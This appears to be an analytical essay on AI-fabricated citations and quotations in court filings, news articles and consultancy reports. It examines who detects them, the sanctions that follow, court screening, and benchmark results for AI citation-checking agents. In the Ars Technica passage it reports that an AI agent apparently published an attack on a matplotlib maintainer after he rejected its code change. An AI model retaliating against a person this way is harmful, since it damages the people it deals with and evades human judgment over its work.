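Counts of cases with invented citations vary by source, even when they cover only errors that a judge has already written about. The UNC Law Library compared three counts in June 2026. Charlotin had 1,058 US cases, while Lexis had put its warning on 889 decisions and Westlaw on 797. Most of the gap came from state courts, where Charlotin had about 340 cases, Lexis 216 and Westlaw 152. One possible reason is that fewer state rulings reach the commercial databases.

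Entries have increased even though ChatGPT models now cite cases more accurately than they did in late 2023. Liu and colleagues gave eight generations of these models, from late 2023 to late 2025, the same 92 requests for legal documents and checked more than 8,000 citations. The share that did not match a real case fell from around 25% in the GPT-3.5 models to 1.23% in a model from mid-2024, then rose to 6.57% in GPT-5.1. Meanwhile, US entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 by October 2026.

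Wider use of AI probably explains much of that growth. In a survey that Hicks cites, 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Courts and opponents have also learned what to look for, which would lead them to catch a larger share of invented citations. The database alone doesn't show how much each change contributed.

In 933 of the 2,203 matters in the database, or 42%, someone cited a real authority for something it does not support. Finding that kind of error requires reading the case, which seems to contradict the idea that outsiders expose only the errors that are easiest to prove. But many of these filings may also have contained an invented case, and once a judge finds one, he or she reads the rest of the brief much more closely. Charlotin's entry for *Mata*, for example, lists seven misrepresented cases alongside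 the ten fabricated ones.

### Who appears in it

People without a lawyer account for most of the US entries. Of 1,492 entries, Vaquill counted 885 (59%) involving self-represented litigants and 587 (39%) involving lawyers. Most of the rest involved people such as expert witnesses and judges. The split had hardly changed in a year. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, had downloaded the database in October 2025 and found 160 cases with self-represented litigants (58%) and 114 with lawyers (42%). However, Liu and colleagues report that the self-represented share has risen every year.

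As with Lee's UK figures, these shares do not show which group makes more errors. Errors may also be caught more often in one group than in the other. Courts expect to find mistakes in filings by people without legal training and may check them more closely, while a well-known firm's name may make a reader less suspicious.

For *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn read the court orders in the 114 cases, which ran from June 2023 to early October 2025, and looked up the firms involved. There were 129 firms, counting two government offices. Half were lawyers working alone, another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers, and only two had more than 1,000. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases, 18 of which involved some version of ChatGPT.

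Pfefferkorn points out that solo lawyers have heavy caseloads and little support, which makes an unchecked draft more likely. But small practices make up much of the American legal profession, and the study does not compare their share of the fakes with their share of all filings, so it does not establish that they are more careless than large firms. Large firms may also have more staff to catch a fake before it reaches a court, in which case their AI tools could invent just as many citations without the public hearing of them.

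### Who notices first

There seems to be no published count of how often opponents find the error and how often courts do. Pfefferkorn's sample mixes the two kinds of case, and Charlotin's database has no column for who found the error. Bloomberg Law reports only that opponents "often" point out fakes and judges "sometimes" find them.

The table sorts 15 cases for which published accounts indicate who first noticed the invented citations. Fourteen led to court rulings against the person who filed the paper or their client. The other is the Prince Global bankruptcy, in which the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell admitted its errors in a letter to the judge.

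| Who noticed first | Matters | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Opponent | *Mata v. Avianca*; *Williams v. Honl*; *Montes v. Suns Legacy Partners*; *Support Community v. MPH International*; *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty*; *LeTennier*; an Illinois case with a $59,500 award; Prince Global Holdings | 8 |
| Another defendant in the same case | *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue* | 1 |
| Judge or court staff | *Noland v. Land of the Free*; *Dec v. Mullin*; *Perez-Castillo v. Blanche*; a Texas ruling by Judge Garcia Marmolejo; a New York ruling by Magistrate Judge Dunst | 5 |
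| Special master appointed by the court | *Lacey v. State Farm* | 1 |

Another party noticed the invented citations first in nine of the 15 matters, and the court or its appointee did in six. The sample is not random. Eight of the matters come from Barago's *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (2026), which urges lawyers to check their opponents' citations and so features lawyers who did. The other seven come from Castel's ruling, Bloomberg Law, the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*, UIC Law Library's *Hallucinated Law vs. the Duty to Verify* and Charlotin's entry for *Lacey*. Among those seven, the court or its appointee noticed first in four and another party in three.

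Even if the 15 were a random draw, the true share of errors found by other parties could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. The sample does show that both opponents and courts catch invented citations. If opponents found 60% of the fakes and courts independently found half of the rest, together they would find 80%. In practice their checks are not fully independent, because a well-disguised fake is harder for both to find.

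Judges do not see it as their job to provide a second check for invented citations. "There are scant resources to spare ferreting out erroneous AI citations", Judge Garcia Marmolejo wrote in July 2025. The work may also be growing, because Liu and colleagues found that newer ChatGPT models put more citations in each document and cite less famous cases, which a judge or clerk is less likely to know from memory.

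### What the finder gains and the offender pays

In the United States each side normally pays its own lawyers, but a judge can order a side that filed fake citations to pay for the work they caused the other side. In *Williams v. Honl*, an Oregon appeals court awarded just over $8,000 to the side that found the errors, after that side submitted a detailed bill to support its request. In *Montes*, a federal court in Arizona ordered the plaintiff's lawyers and their firms to pay for the hours the other side had spent identifying the fabricated citations and seeking sanctions. The $59,500 Illinois award reported by Bloomberg Law also went to the law firm that found the fake citations.

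A court may refuse to award costs to a party that did not help expose the invented citations. In *Jimenez-Fogarty*, two defendants pointed out the invented cases, and a third asked for costs only after the judge had demanded an explanation. The judge denied the third defendant's request. According to the ABA Journal, judges have also refused costs to lawyers who missed an opponent's fake citations.

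These awards encourage checking less than they might seem to, because they only cover work on a filing that turns out to be bad. Suppose a lawyer spends $200 checking the citations in each of 20 briefs, finds a fake in one, and spends another $6,000 exposing it. If the judge orders the other side to pay $6,200, that covers the lawyer's work on that brief but not the $3,800 spent checking the other 19. A lawyer who exposes a fake citation normally gets only expenses, not a reward like the ones under the False Claims Act.

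The larger reward for an opponent who exposes fake citations is an advantage in the case. *Flycatcher* was a trademark dispute in which one defendant, Affable, filed a brief with 13 fake citations and invented quotations attributed to eight real cases. A co-defendant's lawyer asked Affable's lawyer to correct the brief, then wrote to the judge when no correction came. Affable's lawyer went on to file more AI-generated material and gave untrue answers at a hearing. The judge entered a default judgment against Affable, so it lost without a trial. In *Support Community*, the judge let the defendant refile its motion without the fake citations but barred it from adding replacements.

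The penalties are usually modest. Rodriguez found that individual lawyers in federal cases were fined between $250 and $7,500. Vaquill calculated a median of $3,000 among the US lawyer entries that gave an amount, though these amounts include both fines and orders to pay the other side. The largest was $110,204.38, in the Oregon case *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. The lawyers had deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law those cases were supposed to support, which the court called a cover-up.

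Rodriguez argues that the sanctions have failed to deter lawyers because the number of cases keeps rising. But the number would also rise if lawyers became more careful while many more of them started using AI.

How lawyers respond when caught seems to make a large difference to the consequences they face. *After the Hallucination* (Feldman, 2026) reviewed 100 recent US cases involving lawyers and found that those who promptly admitted the error suffered serious consequences much less often than those who misled the court or blamed someone else. Lawyers with small errors may find it easier to confess, so candour may not explain the whole difference. But individual rulings also suggest that candour matters. A Colorado lawyer discovered his fake citations before a hearing, kept quiet and then falsely blamed an intern. He was suspended for a year and a day, of which he had to serve 90 days.

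On 9 April 2026, Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street firm, filed an emergency motion in the US bankruptcy case of Prince Global Holdings. Legal Cheek reported that opposing counsel, Boies Schiller Flexner, found that the motion misquoted the Bankruptcy Code, misdescribed several authorities and cited a case that did not exist. Boies Schiller Flexner alerted Sullivan & Cromwell, which quickly admitted the errors. According to Above the Law (2026), the partner in charge, Andrew Dietderich, learned of the problem on Thursday 16 April and wrote to the judge two days later.

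In the letter, Dietderich apologized, listed the errors, and explained that the firm's lawyers had not followed its comprehensive policies and training on the use of AI. By then the firm had reviewed its other filings in the case and found some clerical mistakes but no more errors that it attributed to AI, according to Law360's *Sullivan & Cromwell Alerts SDNY To AI Errors In Ch. 15 Case*. The firm had advised OpenAI on deploying AI safely and had far more people to check a brief than most of the firms in Pfefferkorn's sample, yet an opponent found the fake citation. The judge had the firm's admission nine days after the filing, compared with 85 days in *Mata*.

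## When nobody in the courtroom checks

An opposing lawyer who can win without opening the cases in a brief may never find out that some of them are fake.

That seems to have happened in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (2025), a California Court of Appeal case about unpaid wages and commissions. Sylvia Noland's lawyer, Amir Mostafavi, drafted the appeal briefs, had ChatGPT "enhance" them, and ran the results through other AI tools to check for errors. He did not read the enhanced versions before filing them. Of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief, 21 were fabricated. Most of the cases existed, but they did not contain the quoted words.

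Noland mainly argued that the trial judge had no power to consider a second request to decide the case without a trial. California's Supreme Court had rejected that argument in 2005, and that precedent was enough to defeat it. The defendants answered Noland's points but did not notice the fake quotations. The appeal judges found them and fined Mostafavi $10,000, payable to the court. The judges refused the defendants' request for legal fees because the defendants had not raised the issue of the fake quotations, appeared to have learned of it from the court, and had not filed a statement of their fees.

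In *Dec v. Mullin*, a federal appeal that the Seventh Circuit decided in March 2026, a Polish citizen named Danuta Dec challenged the refusal of an immigration waiver. Her brief cited two non-existent cases and an invented quotation in its section on the standard of review, which sets out how closely an appeal court should examine the decision below. These citations mainly supported a point that nobody disputed. The government's lawyers missed the errors, and the judges raised them at oral argument. The judges admonished Dec's lawyer and added that the government's failure to catch the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

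A check is worthwhile when q × d × B > c. For the government's lawyers, B was close to zero, because proving that the cases were fake would not have changed a standard that both sides accepted.

Dec's lawyer denied using AI and thought she had copied the passage from an older brief, which she could not find. The judges found her denial plausible. If her account is right, the same fakes may be in an earlier filing that nobody challenged.

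Opponents are more likely to check citations when the cited law could decide the case. In the California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras*, a hotly contested case about a protective order for a child, the father's closing brief contained fictitious case law. The mother's lawyer quickly pointed it out to the trial court.

### Invented cases in a judge's own order

Judges often ask one side's lawyer to write up a ruling for them to sign. If neither the lawyer nor the judge looks up the cited cases, a case made up by an AI system can pass from a brief into a court order.

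A San Diego family court signed such an order in a dispute over a dog. Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of Kyra, who lived with his former partner, Leslie Ann Munoz. Munoz's cousin, the lawyer Roxanne Bonar, represented her for free and relied on two cases, *Marriage of Twigg* and *Marriage of Teegarden*. According to the appeal ruling, reprinted in the State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice*, *Twigg* does not exist, and the citation given for it leads to a criminal case. The real *Teegarden* has a different citation and concerns support payments to a disabled husband. Munoz had found *Twigg* in a Reddit article by a blogger.

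Torres's lawyer responded to Munoz's filing without noticing the problem. In September 2024 the court commissioner ruled against Torres and told his lawyer to draft the order. She cited both cases in it, and the commissioner signed it.

Torres's side spotted the fakes during the appeal, at least eleven months after the hearing. Bonar insisted that *Twigg* was real and supplied a decision date and two more citations for it, all of them fictitious. She later conceded that AI tools may have produced them. The appeal court fined her $5,000.

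Torres gained nothing from the discovery. The appeal court agreed that a judge who relies on fictional cases abuses their discretion, but held that Torres had lost the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order and not objected to the cases in it.

Land (2026), writing for the Georgia Supreme Court in *Payne v. State*, describes a murder case in which the prosecution introduced false citations. Hannah Payne, who was serving life plus 13 years, asked for a new trial. An assistant district attorney used AI to draft the State's opposition and a proposed order, and did not check the citations. In September 2025 the trial court denied the request in an order that the prosecutor had largely prepared. The order contained at least nine citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point.

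The Supreme Court found the errors after the trial court had missed them. At oral argument in March 2026, the prosecutor said she did not believe the citations had been in her draft. Nine days later she admitted using AI and identified twelve more bad citations in her trial court briefs. Land does not mention whether Payne's own lawyers had noticed anything.

In May 2026 the Supreme Court suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months and cancelled the trial court's order. It told the trial court to issue a new one that neither side's lawyers had prepared. Payne therefore still had no valid ruling on her request nearly eight months after the trial court first ruled on it.

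Payne got a new ruling and Torres did not, apparently because Torres's own lawyer had drafted the faulty order. Another Georgia court ruled similarly to *Payne* in *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), reversing an order because the fake cases it cited made a meaningful appeal impossible.

Both errors came to light because somebody appealed. If the losing side accepts an order, or cannot afford to appeal, nobody may look up its citations. California has a standard that judges who use AI should verify its output, but the judges in the Torres case noted that the standard seems to cover only AI used by judges and their staff. They recommended rules for orders that the parties draft.

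### Whether lawyers must check the other side's citations

Several judges now criticise lawyers who miss an opponent's fake citations. Eugene Volokh, a law professor, collected examples in *Obligation to Cite-Check the Cases Cited by the Other Side*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a Minnesota judge, Laurie Miller, discovered that some cited cases did not exist only after the hearing, when she looked up the key authorities herself. The opposing lawyer admitted that he had not reviewed them. Miller wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense". If the lawyer had checked, she could have taken the problem into account when she heard the argument.

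Other judges worry about the result of the case. In Texas, Judge Garcia Marmolejo warned that undetected fakes could lead to "an outcome unsupported by law", and a federal judge in Mississippi later quoted her. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, appeal judges questioned two lawyers who had failed to report an opponent's fakes. The city's lawyer said she had read the briefs but had focused on a different issue.

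Volokh at first doubted that lawyers should check everything. They will naturally read a case that the other side's argument depends on, but many citations support minor points that nobody contests. Westlaw has a tool that checks a whole document at once, but the client still has to pay for a lawyer to examine each apparent error, rule out typos and write up the result.

Suppose one brief in 50 contains a fake, and a bulk check takes half an hour of a lawyer's time at $400 an hour. Clients would together pay $10,000 for each bad brief exposed, as much as the fine in *Noland*. A client whose case does not depend on the fake gains little from the check. Most of the benefit goes to the court and to people in later cases, who might otherwise rely on a ruling that repeats the fake.

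Volokh has changed his mind about what is prudent and now advises lawyers who have Westlaw to run its tool on their opponents' filings, because judges get annoyed with lawyers who miss fakes. The checks still cost clients as much as before.

Lawyers do not yet seem to have a formal duty to check their opponents' citations. Hoffee and Berman, in *Court Suggests That Opposing Counsel Also Failed to Check Citations*, point out that Rule 11 applies to what a lawyer signs. The rule would probably not support sanctioning a lawyer who merely missed an opponent's fake citation, unless that lawyer repeated it in a signed response. Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, told the ABA Journal in *More courts are coming down on ‘non-offending counsel’ for AI missteps* that sanctioning lawyers whose own filings are accurate would be "somewhat of a slippery slope".

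April Dawson, an associate dean at North Carolina Central University's law school, argues in the same article that lawyers already owe it to their clients to read the cases an opponent relies on. Her argument is persuasive for cases that could affect the outcome, as in *Nuvola*, but much less so for the undisputed standard of review in *Dec*. The lawyer who cites a case can check it with the least extra work, because that lawyer should have read it anyway.

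Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer’s Duty* concludes from *Noland* that, for now, the main penalty for missing a fake is losing a possible fee award. That penalty is a weak incentive to check, because it only matters if somebody else finds the fake.

### Checking without a paid database

The judges in *Dec* wrote that checking citations is "easier now than ever" because lawyers can submit entire briefs to Westlaw or LexisNexis. That only helps people who subscribe. Bonar had no paid research service when she defended *Twigg*, and people without a lawyer rarely have access to such a service.

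Free searches fail to confirm many real cases. Liu and colleagues collected federal appeal briefs containing 27,949 distinct citations, and the free database CourtListener could not match 2,854 of them, about one in ten. Most of those used Westlaw's or Lexis's own reference numbers. At that rate, a free search would miss three or four citations in a brief with 35 genuine ones. A self-represented litigant could easily mistake those for fakes, or assume that the other side's fake citations were real cases the search had missed. PACER, the official system for federal court records, is another place to look, but it charges by the page.

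Courts still punish self-represented litigants for fake citations. In August 2026, a California appeal court ordered a husband and wife without a lawyer to pay the other side's legal fees because they had relied on non-existent authorities, according to the California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026). Liu and colleagues warn that if courts keep raising penalties without improving access, such people may give up on AI or find that hiring a lawyer is cheaper and less risky. A duty to check the other side's citations would add to their burden. The judges who have suggested this duty were addressing lawyers, and it would be hard to justify extending it to people who cannot see the records.

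Subscribing to a legal research service does not guarantee a proper check either. Demir describes an October 2026 case in which the person who wrote several filings had taken legal propositions from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

### Disclosure, certification and screening

Some courts require people to disclose that they used AI. This helps the judge and the opponent see which filings to check more closely, but it relies on the filer knowing where the text came from. Munoz got *Twigg* from a Reddit article, and Torres's lawyer put it in the draft order after Bonar had cited it, so both may have had no AI use to disclose. If her account is right, Dec's lawyer would truthfully have said that she had not used AI. Disclosure also does little to single out the risky filings if most lawyers use AI.

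Certification rules require the filer to vouch for the citations, whatever their source. Florida's May 2026 rule covers whether the authorities exist. A Texas proposal goes further and would require signers to state that their citations, quotations and holdings (what a court decided on a point of law) are not fabricated. The State Bar of California took public comments until 4 May 2026 on a proposal to require lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. In October Demir still described the Texas and California rules as proposals.

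Most of the cases in Mostafavi's brief were real, so a certificate that they existed would have missed the 21 fake quotations, which the Texas wording would cover.

A certificate does not prove that anybody checked. Rule 11 already treats a signature as a promise of reasonable inquiry, and even before *Payne*, Georgia's Supreme Court required lawyers to check their filings carefully. Mostafavi might have signed one in good faith, since he had asked several AI tools to look for errors. An explicit certificate is useful mainly because a lawyer who signs one can hardly claim not to have known about the duty. It may also prompt some people to look up a case they would otherwise have trusted.

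Screening documents at filing does not depend on the filer's honesty or the opponent's motives. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, in *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations*, suggest that courts run an automated check when or before a document is filed. Staff could then ask the filer to correct any errors before the other side has to respond. Los Angeles County and Stanford have already introduced AI tools that look for defects in requests for default judgments. In these cases the defendant has usually not responded, so nobody is there to object.

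Screening would have helped most in *Dec* and *Noland*, where the opponent had little reason to check citations. It would also give self-represented litigants a check they cannot afford. But if automated screening often flags genuine citations, staff could spend more time clearing them than the screening saves. Liu and colleagues also want courts' guides for self-represented litigants to explain hallucinations and possible sanctions, and to point to tools for checking citations.

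### How well AI can check citations

To measure this, Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a test made up of 1,300 short texts. They took 1,000 excerpts from 245 federal appeal briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers had tools like ChatGPT, and planted errors in half of the excerpts. The other 300 texts are statements by language models about what a particular case decided. The researchers checked these by hand and found that only 42 were right.

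They planted five types of error, based on ones that courts had found in real filings. The table shows the share of each type that each of two AI agents found. An agent is a model that works in steps and can use tools. These two could search CourtListener and the web, and read court opinions. The first used OpenAI's GPT-5, and the second was Anthropic's Claude Code, running the newer Opus 4.8 model.

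| Type of error | How the researchers made it | Found by GPT-5 | Found by Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-existent citation | Cited a series of law reports that does not exist | 100% | 93.5% |
| Wrong case name | Paired a real citation with the name of another case | 100% | 83.8% |
| Wrong page | Kept the right case but changed the page number | 52.8% | 3.6% |
| Misquotation | Replaced one or two words with synonyms | 95.2% | 71.7% |
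| Misrepresentation | Changed what the case supposedly decided, or used a model's false statement | 83.2% | 66.4% |

An invented series of law reports is easy to spot, so the perfect score on non-existent citations is less impressive than it looks. Fakes in real filings often borrow a genuine citation, as *Twigg* did. Those fakes belong in the second row, where GPT-5 also found them all. The misquotations were probably harder to spot than Mostafavi's, since most of the words were correct.

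#### Recall, precision and F1

Recall is the share of actual errors that a checker finds. The GPT-5 agent's overall recall was 84.4%, compared with 58.2% for GPT-5 without tools. A checker could reach 100% recall by flagging everything, so recall has to be read with precision, the share of flags that are correct.

F1 combines the two into one score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

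It is high only when both are high. GPT-5's F1 was 55.0%, and rearranging the formula gives its precision:

precision = F1 × recall ÷ (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 ÷ (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

The paper reports 40.8%. For every 100 errors, then, the agent finds about 84, misses 16 and raises about 122 false alarms.

Claude Code had the opposite trade-off. Its recall was only 62.8%, but its precision was 76.1%, and its F1 of 68.8% was the best in the study. For every 100 errors present, it finds about 63 and raises about 20 false alarms.

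#### What happens when errors are rare

These precision figures apply to LePhantomCite, a test in which about a quarter of the citations are bad. The share is presumably much lower in ordinary filings, so there are far more sound citations that could be flagged by mistake.

Liu and colleagues count passages of text, not citations or whole briefs, and one citation can produce several flags, so converting their results to citations gives only a rough estimate. The agents were scored on 390 of the texts, and the published recall figures are consistent with a total of 314 errors in them, of which GPT-5 found 265. At 40.8% precision, GPT-5 must have raised about 650 flags. About 385 of those were false alarms, or about one per text. The texts average 3.5 citations each, most of them sound, so GPT-5 raised roughly 37 false alarms per 100 sound citations. The same calculation gives 6 for Claude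 Code.

If b is the share of citations that are bad, r is recall and f is the number of false alarms per sound citation, then:

precision = b × r ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

The next table applies this to 10,000 citations, assuming that each bad citation contains one error and that the agents do as well on real briefs as they did in the test.

| Bad citations | Agent | Errors found | False alarms | Flags that are correct |
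|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 (5%) | GPT-5 | 422 | about 3,500 | 11% |
| 500 (5%) | Claude Code | 314 | about 570 | 36% |
| 100 (1%) | GPT-5 | 84 | about 3,700 | 2% |
| 100 (1%) | Claude Code | 63 | about 590 | 10% |

A brief with 35 sound citations would get about 13 false alarms from GPT-5 and two from Claude Code. A court that screened every filing would probably prefer Claude Code, even though it misses more bad citations. A lawyer checking their own draft might prefer GPT-5, because they know the cases and can dismiss a false alarm quickly. Neither agent is reliable enough for a court to reject a filing without a person checking the flags.

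Some apparent false alarms were real mistakes. The agents found more than ten errors that human authors had made in the original briefs, such as *Plyer v. Doe* instead of *Plyler v. Doe*. The researchers corrected the answer key before calculating the scores.

Long briefs could cause more trouble than the short test excerpts. The longest brief the researchers collected has more than 1,000 citations. Even on the excerpts, GPT-5 took 15.3 steps on average and hit its 30-step limit in 29.5% of them. It often repeated failed searches. For more than a third of the missed errors that the researchers examined, it ran out of steps before it finished checking.

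#### Results from newer models

Liu and colleagues tested no model later than Opus 4.8, and models have improved since then. Demir tested several later models on a related task. Each model read a passage from a court opinion and chose which of several holdings the cited case stood for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir had removed the right answer, so the model should have chosen "none".

The text-generating models often chose a wrong holding instead. Gemini 3.8 Flash did so for 37.8% of those questions, and the much older GPT-4o-mini for 85.6%. The most cautious system was Jev, a "decision model" that gives a probability for each option instead of writing an answer. It chose a wrong holding for 30.1% of them, but it also answered "none" to 26.2% of the questions that did have a right answer.

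Demir halved one text-generating model's wrong citations by accepting its answer only when a decision model agreed. Answers on which the two disagreed would go to a person. Most of the models were cheap, and Demir ran the text-generating ones with little or no reasoning, so the strongest current models may do considerably better.

#### The limits of public records

AI models are good at checking claims about a case when they have its full text. In *When Citations Mislead*, Demir and Canbaz (2026) gave models complete decisions from New York's highest court and 3,396 claims about them. The models had to judge whether the decision supported each claim, contradicted it or did not address it. The best models were right up to 97% of the time. Their performance fell most when a claim mentioned a plausible precedent that the decision did not cite.

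The agents in LePhantomCite had to find the text of the opinions themselves, and 19.9% of the opinions they retrieved had no usable text or no page numbers. For many cases, only Westlaw and Lexis have the page numbers, which helps explain why every model struggled with wrong pages.

Gaps in the free records also cause false alarms. Of the 132 genuine citations missing from CourtListener, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% as errors, GPT-5 flagged 25.0% and Claude Code flagged 10.9%. GPT-5 confirmed 40 of the 132 in other ways, for example by finding another court document that cited the same case. Claude Code often searched for the text of the opinion instead of its reference number. That kind of search can show that a case exists but not that the number is right.

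Free access to every opinion would remove many of these obstacles, but it would not make GPT-5 precise, because the 33 missing citations it wrongly flagged account for only about a tenth of its estimated 385 false alarms. Better access would probably help more with wrong page numbers, since even the best model cannot confirm a page number from a text that has none, unless it finds another document that quotes the passage and gives the page.

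## Invented quotations and sources in news articles and consultants' reports

A lawyer has to read the other side's brief, but nobody has the job of challenging a news article or a consultant's report. Most people who read an article want the news and would gain nothing from looking up a quotation. An invented quotation or source therefore tends to go unnoticed until the text happens to reach somebody who already knows it is wrong, such as the person quoted or a specialist in the subject.

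For a reader like that, d is close to 1 and c is close to zero in the rule q × d × B > c, so even a small gain makes it worth speaking up.

### Three discoveries

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the widely used charting program matplotlib, rejected a code change from what appeared to be an AI agent. The agent apparently responded by publishing an attack on him, and he described the incident on his blog. On 13 February the technology site Ars Technica published an article with several quotations that it credited to the blog. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* cites one two-sentence quotation, about "the boundary between human intent and machine output", that does not appear in the blog.

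Shambaugh updated his blog to say that he had never spoken to Ars Technica and that the quotations were not his. 404 Media reported that Ars Technica pulled the article later that Friday, but TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* (2026) dates the removal to two days later, when the editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, published an apology.

The reporter responsible, Benj Edwards, said he had been working in bed with a fever and had tried to use an AI tool to extract exact quotations from the blog. The tool refused because the post described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and ended up with a paraphrase that he mistook for Shambaugh's words. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI tools, and PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* reports his theory that the tool had made something up because it could not read the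 blog. If Edwards's account is right, Shambaugh correctly identified the error but not its cause, which outsiders usually can't see.

Peter Vandermeersch's invented quotations lasted much longer. He once edited the Dutch newspaper NRC and later ran the Irish arm of its owner, the publishing group Mediahuis. In October 2025 he became a fellow at Mediahuis and started writing a newsletter about journalism. Some of the posts also ran in the group's Irish newspapers.

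In early March 2026, Menno van den Bos, a Dutch freelance journalist, grew suspicious of Vandermeersch's write-up of a special issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review* (CJR) and contacted the magazine. Vandermeersch had quoted eight people from the issue, but none of the quotations appeared there. One of the eight was Emily Bell, a professor at Columbia University, who tells the story in CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026).

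According to The Irish Times' *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist after admission of using AI material* (2026), NRC then checked the quotations in the rest of the newsletter against the articles and studies Vandermeersch had named as his sources. It found that 15 of his 53 posts contained quotations missing from those sources. Seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had not made the statements there or, as far as they could remember, anywhere else. NRC published its findings on 19 March, about two weeks after van den Bos wrote to CJR and five months after Vandermeersch started the job. Mediahuis suspended him, and the *Irish Independent* removed eight of his articles from its website.

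*Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026) reports that Vandermeersch himself found AI-generated quotations in two of his articles in 2025 but did not correct them. NRC, which exposed them, has the same owner as the newsletter, Mediahuis, so it was not fully independent organisationally. But Mediahuis stood to lose from the story, and NRC checked the quotations against sources that neither it nor Vandermeersch controlled.

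The third discovery concerned a 237-page report on automated penalties in the welfare system, which the Australian Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published in July 2025. The department paid the consultancy Deloitte AU$440,000 for it. Chris Rudge, who researches health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed that the report credited a book to Lisa Burton Crawford, a professor of constitutional law at the same university. In an Associated Press story carried by Newsday (2025), he recalled knowing at once that the book was "either hallucinated by AI or the world's best kept secret", because he had never heard of it and its title suggested a subject outside Crawford's field.

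Rudge found up to 20 errors. An invented quotation from a federal court judgment worried him most, because the government would rely on the report to tell whether it was following the law. He alerted journalists, and the *Australian Financial Review* ran the story in late August (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). On 3 October, the department put a corrected version online that disclosed Deloitte's use of an OpenAI model.

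In Canada, similar errors in another Deloitte report took six months to come out. The government of Newfoundland and Labrador paid nearly $1.6 million for the 526-page report on its health workforce, which it released in May 2025. That November, the Independent, a news outlet that covers the province, found citations to papers that did not exist, according to *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025). One of the supposed authors, the nursing professor Gail Tomblin Murphy, said she had worked with only three of the six co-authors listed with her.

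### Who recognises a fake

All of these fakes used the name of a real person or publication. Such names make a chatbot's claim sound credible, but they also give a reader something to check. Rudge could doubt the book attributed to Crawford without searching a database, but a reader who did not know Crawford's work would have had to search library catalogues. Van den Bos's discovery required less specialist knowledge, since anyone could have opened the CJR issue and looked for the quotations, though hardly anyone had a reason to.

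People seldom seem to discover that they have been misquoted. Shambaugh did, but van den Bos and NRC alerted Bell, and Rudge noticed Crawford's nonexistent book. The person misquoted is more useful for confirming whether a quotation is real, and even then may hesitate. *Peter Vandermeersch controversy illustrates AI challenge more vividly than anything he wrote* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that when NRC asked Bell whether she had called "immersive understanding" the next frontier of journalism, she replied, "I certainly hope not, because it makes me sound like an idiot". She then spent some time searching for where she might have said it.

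Each discoverer also needed a way to reach the public. Shambaugh had a blog that reporters were already reading. Rudge went to the press, and Deloitte's corrected version is dated about a month after the newspaper story. If no newspaper had been interested, he could still have written to the department, but it might not have acted.

*Press Gazette*, a British journalism trade publication, keeps a list of cases in which the use of AI in news has gone wrong. The April 2026 version, *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), has 12 entries, which the table sorts by who first raised the problem.

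| Who first raised the problem | Entries | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Another news outlet | Articles by "Victoria Goldiee"; articles by "Margaux Blanchard"; Business Insider's wider review; fake experts in UK and US media; Sports Illustrated | 5 |
| A reader or outside expert | A New York Times book review; Crikey | 2 |
| The publication's own editors | Mississippi Free Press; The Grind | 2 |
| Not stated | Three gaming sites; a summer reading list of books that do not exist; CNET | 3 |

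The Blanchard entry could also go in the third row, because *Wired* had already withdrawn its Blanchard article before *Press Gazette* exposed the rest. None of the nine entries with a known origin began with a complaint from a misquoted person. For example, Nicholas Hune-Brown, a Toronto editor, became suspicious after Goldiee pitched him a story. He then contacted people quoted in her earlier articles, and they denied having spoken to her.

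The editors who caught fakes in their own publications mostly did so from clues outside the text. The *Mississippi Free Press* had already published a column when the author sent an invoice under a different name. *Wired* became suspicious over an unusual request for payment, and *The Grind* realised that a supposed local restaurant reviewer was not in Canada. Readers do not see invoices, so they could not have caught these writers in the same way.

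The list is a poor guide to who finds most errors. It covers only what *Press Gazette* considers the main cases, and *Press Gazette* asks readers to send in others. Some entries come from its own investigations, which raises the count in the first row. Most concern fake authors or undisclosed use of AI, and few concern invented quotations in real reporters' work. The April version omits the Ars Technica and Vandermeersch cases, although both had been reported by then.

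### One error leads to many

Proving one error makes it worth looking for others in the same work, because it raises the chance of finding another (q in the rule). Van den Bos's doubts about one write-up led to findings in 15 posts. Business Insider started with two essays by Blanchard and eventually removed 38 essays by various supposed authors.

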